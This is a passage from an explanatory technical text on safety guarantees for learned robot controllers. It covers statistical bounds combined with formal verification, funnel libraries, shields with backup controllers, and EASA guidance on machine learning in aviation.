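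Ma and colleagues name perfect observation of the state as the main remaining assumption. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to avoid this assumption for policies that use images. They train several small networks to imitate the image-based controller using only a few state variables, such as position and speed. A verifier can analyze these networks, and conformal prediction bounds how far they differ from the original controller, in either their actions or the resulting runs. The method expands the reachable sets by this bound. The team tested it on three standard control tasks. The guarantee covers only images like those in the calibration runs.

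### A proof inside each sampled environment

Engineers can also use verification to check safety within each sampled environment and statistics to generalize to new environments. Suppose they draw 1,000 corridors at random and use a verifier to check whether the robot is safe in each one under every push of up to 10 cm. If the verifier proves safety in all 1,000, then at 99% confidence the robot is safe under every such push in at least 99.54% of new corridors. If it returns "unknown" in 20 of them, the engineers count those as failures, and the guarantee falls to at least 96.7% of new corridors.

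This guarantee is stronger than one from ordinary test runs, because it covers any pattern of pushes, including the worst one for that corridor. But engineers need a model of each corridor that the verifier can use, and the proofs take time. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary obstacle-avoidance network, so 1,000 such proofs would take almost five days. At the 2.3 seconds needed for the network trained on sets of states, they would take 38 minutes.

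Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, avoid most of this work by computing the reachable sets in advance. Their policy doesn't steer directly but chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, each with its own tracking controller. For a simulated car on a five-lane highway, the choices are to move one lane to the left, stay in lane or move one lane to the right. For a simulated drone, there are seven manoeuvres. The method works as follows:

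1. For each manoeuvre, compute a reachable set under the allowed disturbances, called a funnel.
2. Make sure that every state at the end of one funnel lies inside the start of the next, so that the robot can perform manoeuvres in sequence.
3. Simulate the policy in each training environment without disturbances, and count a manoeuvre as failed if any part of its funnel touches an obstacle.
4. Train the policy to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound on this stricter cost.

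The robot stays inside the funnels, so its actual cost in any environment can't exceed the cost of the funnels, whatever the disturbance. A bound on the average cost of the funnels therefore also bounds the average cost of actual runs. Computing a funnel with JuliaReach took about two minutes for the car and five for the drone.

The team used 4,000 training environments and 99% confidence. To measure the true cost, they simulated many new environments with and without random disturbances:

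| Task | Guaranteed cost | Measured, no disturbance | Measured, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Highway, without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

When the policy was trained without funnels, its cost under disturbances exceeded the guaranteed limit. This didn't contradict the guarantee, which covered only environments without disturbances. The policy trained with funnels also did better without disturbances, perhaps because it had learned to keep further away from other vehicles.

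As in Veer and Majumdar's drone experiment, the cost measures how much of a run the robot fails to complete, here as a share of the planned manoeuvres. Gurgen and colleagues interpret a cost of 16.23% to mean that the car gets through at least 83.77% of new environments, but a car that in every run completed nine of its ten manoeuvres and then crashed would have a cost of only 10%.

Gurgen and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the argument about disturbances. A gust moves the drone, so its next depth image differs from the one in the simulation without wind. The policy may then choose a different manoeuvre, whose funnel nobody has checked in that environment. They don't consider this a major challenge because the tracking controllers keep the drone close to its planned path, so the images should be similar.

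Similar images usually lead to the same manoeuvre, but the policy picks the one with the highest score, so a tiny change in the image can alter its choice when two scores are nearly equal. The measured costs stayed within the guaranteed limits, but the tests used random disturbances, and the guarantee is supposed to cover the worst ones. Even under these random disturbances, the drone's measured cost was within 0.7 percentage points of the limit.

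One could repair the argument by checking every manoeuvre the policy might choose from any state at the end of the current funnel, and counting the run as failed if any of them could hit something. In the worst case, the car has 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) possible sequences of manoeuvres and the drone has 7¹⁴ (about 700 billion), but most funnel ends probably allow only one or two choices. A network verifier could also try to prove that the policy makes the same choice from every state at the end of a funnel, but for the drone it would need a description of every depth image the drone could receive there. Both repairs would raise the guaranteed cost, because they count some harmless runs as failures.

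### Shields and backup controllers

Engineers can verify a safety filter instead of the learned policy. Such a filter, often called a shield, switches to a backup controller whenever it rejects the policy's command.

For the corridor robot with pushes of up to 20 cm, suppose that the policy proposes a sideways movement u. If the robot knows its offset x exactly, a shield could use this rule:

> If |x + u| ≤ 49 cm, carry out u. Otherwise, correct half of the offset.

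If the shield accepts the command, the next offset is at most 49 + 20 = 69 cm. If the shield rejects the command and the current offset is at most 69 cm, the next offset is at most 34.5 + 20 = 54.5 cm. The offset therefore never reaches 70 cm, whatever commands the policy chooses, so the proof remains valid after every retraining.

With position errors of up to 29 cm, the shield has to use the estimated offset and reduce its limit from 49 to 20 cm. An accepted command then leads to an offset of at most 20 + 29 + 20 = 69 cm, which is the backup controller's limit. The proof is still valid, but the policy has much less freedom. More accurate sensing would reduce unnecessary interventions.

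In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can trust. It switches to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of the region where that controller can recover. Engineers can also generate a shield automatically from a specification. Reactive synthesis constructs programs that are correct by design and respond to continuous inputs, and Manganaris and colleagues describe how researchers adapted it to produce robot controllers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used such methods to build shields for learning agents from temporal logic rules and a simplified model of the environment.

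If the shield's assumptions hold, engineers no longer need statistics to bound the collision rate, but they still need them to find out whether the robot is useful. A robot whose policy is constantly overruled by the shield may never reach the end of the corridor. If the shield intervenes in 20 of 1,000 test runs, the exact binomial bound gives 99% confidence that it will intervene in at most 3.3% of runs. Engineers can bound how often the robot fails to arrive in the same way, by counting those failures separately.

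Engineers can also use the number of interventions to detect distribution shift. If interventions become much more frequent after the robot moves to a hospital, they learn that something has changed before anyone gets hurt.

If the shield depends on an estimated position, the collision rate is still only as low as the rate of runs with excessive position errors. The engineers have to measure this rate with the shield on, because the shield changes which states the robot visits. A policy trained with a shield may also learn to rely on it and drive close to the limit, which leaves less room for an unexpectedly large error.

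A shield also needs a safe backup action. A slow robot in a corridor can usually stop, but a drone can't stop flying, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. The backup controller for a machine that can't safely stop may be nearly as hard to design and verify as the policy.

### What aviation guidance asks for

In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds for a trained model. They must also define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and demonstrate that the model is stable and robust. EASA recognises formal methods as one possible way to provide some of this evidence.

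EASA and Collins Aerospace studied this use of formal methods in their 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings from sensor data. One property they considered was stability, meaning that a small change in the readings should change the estimate only slightly. A proof of such a property covers only the network, not an aircraft in closed loop.

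The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, not fully autonomous ones. It applies to models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and frozen before approval. A cloned policy could fit this description, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning or one that keeps learning in operation would not.

A generalisation bound alone also can't show that a model meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To use the model in a critical function, designers would need an architecture that keeps its errors from causing accidents, such as an independent monitor with a backup controller.

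The concept paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation and opened it for public comment.
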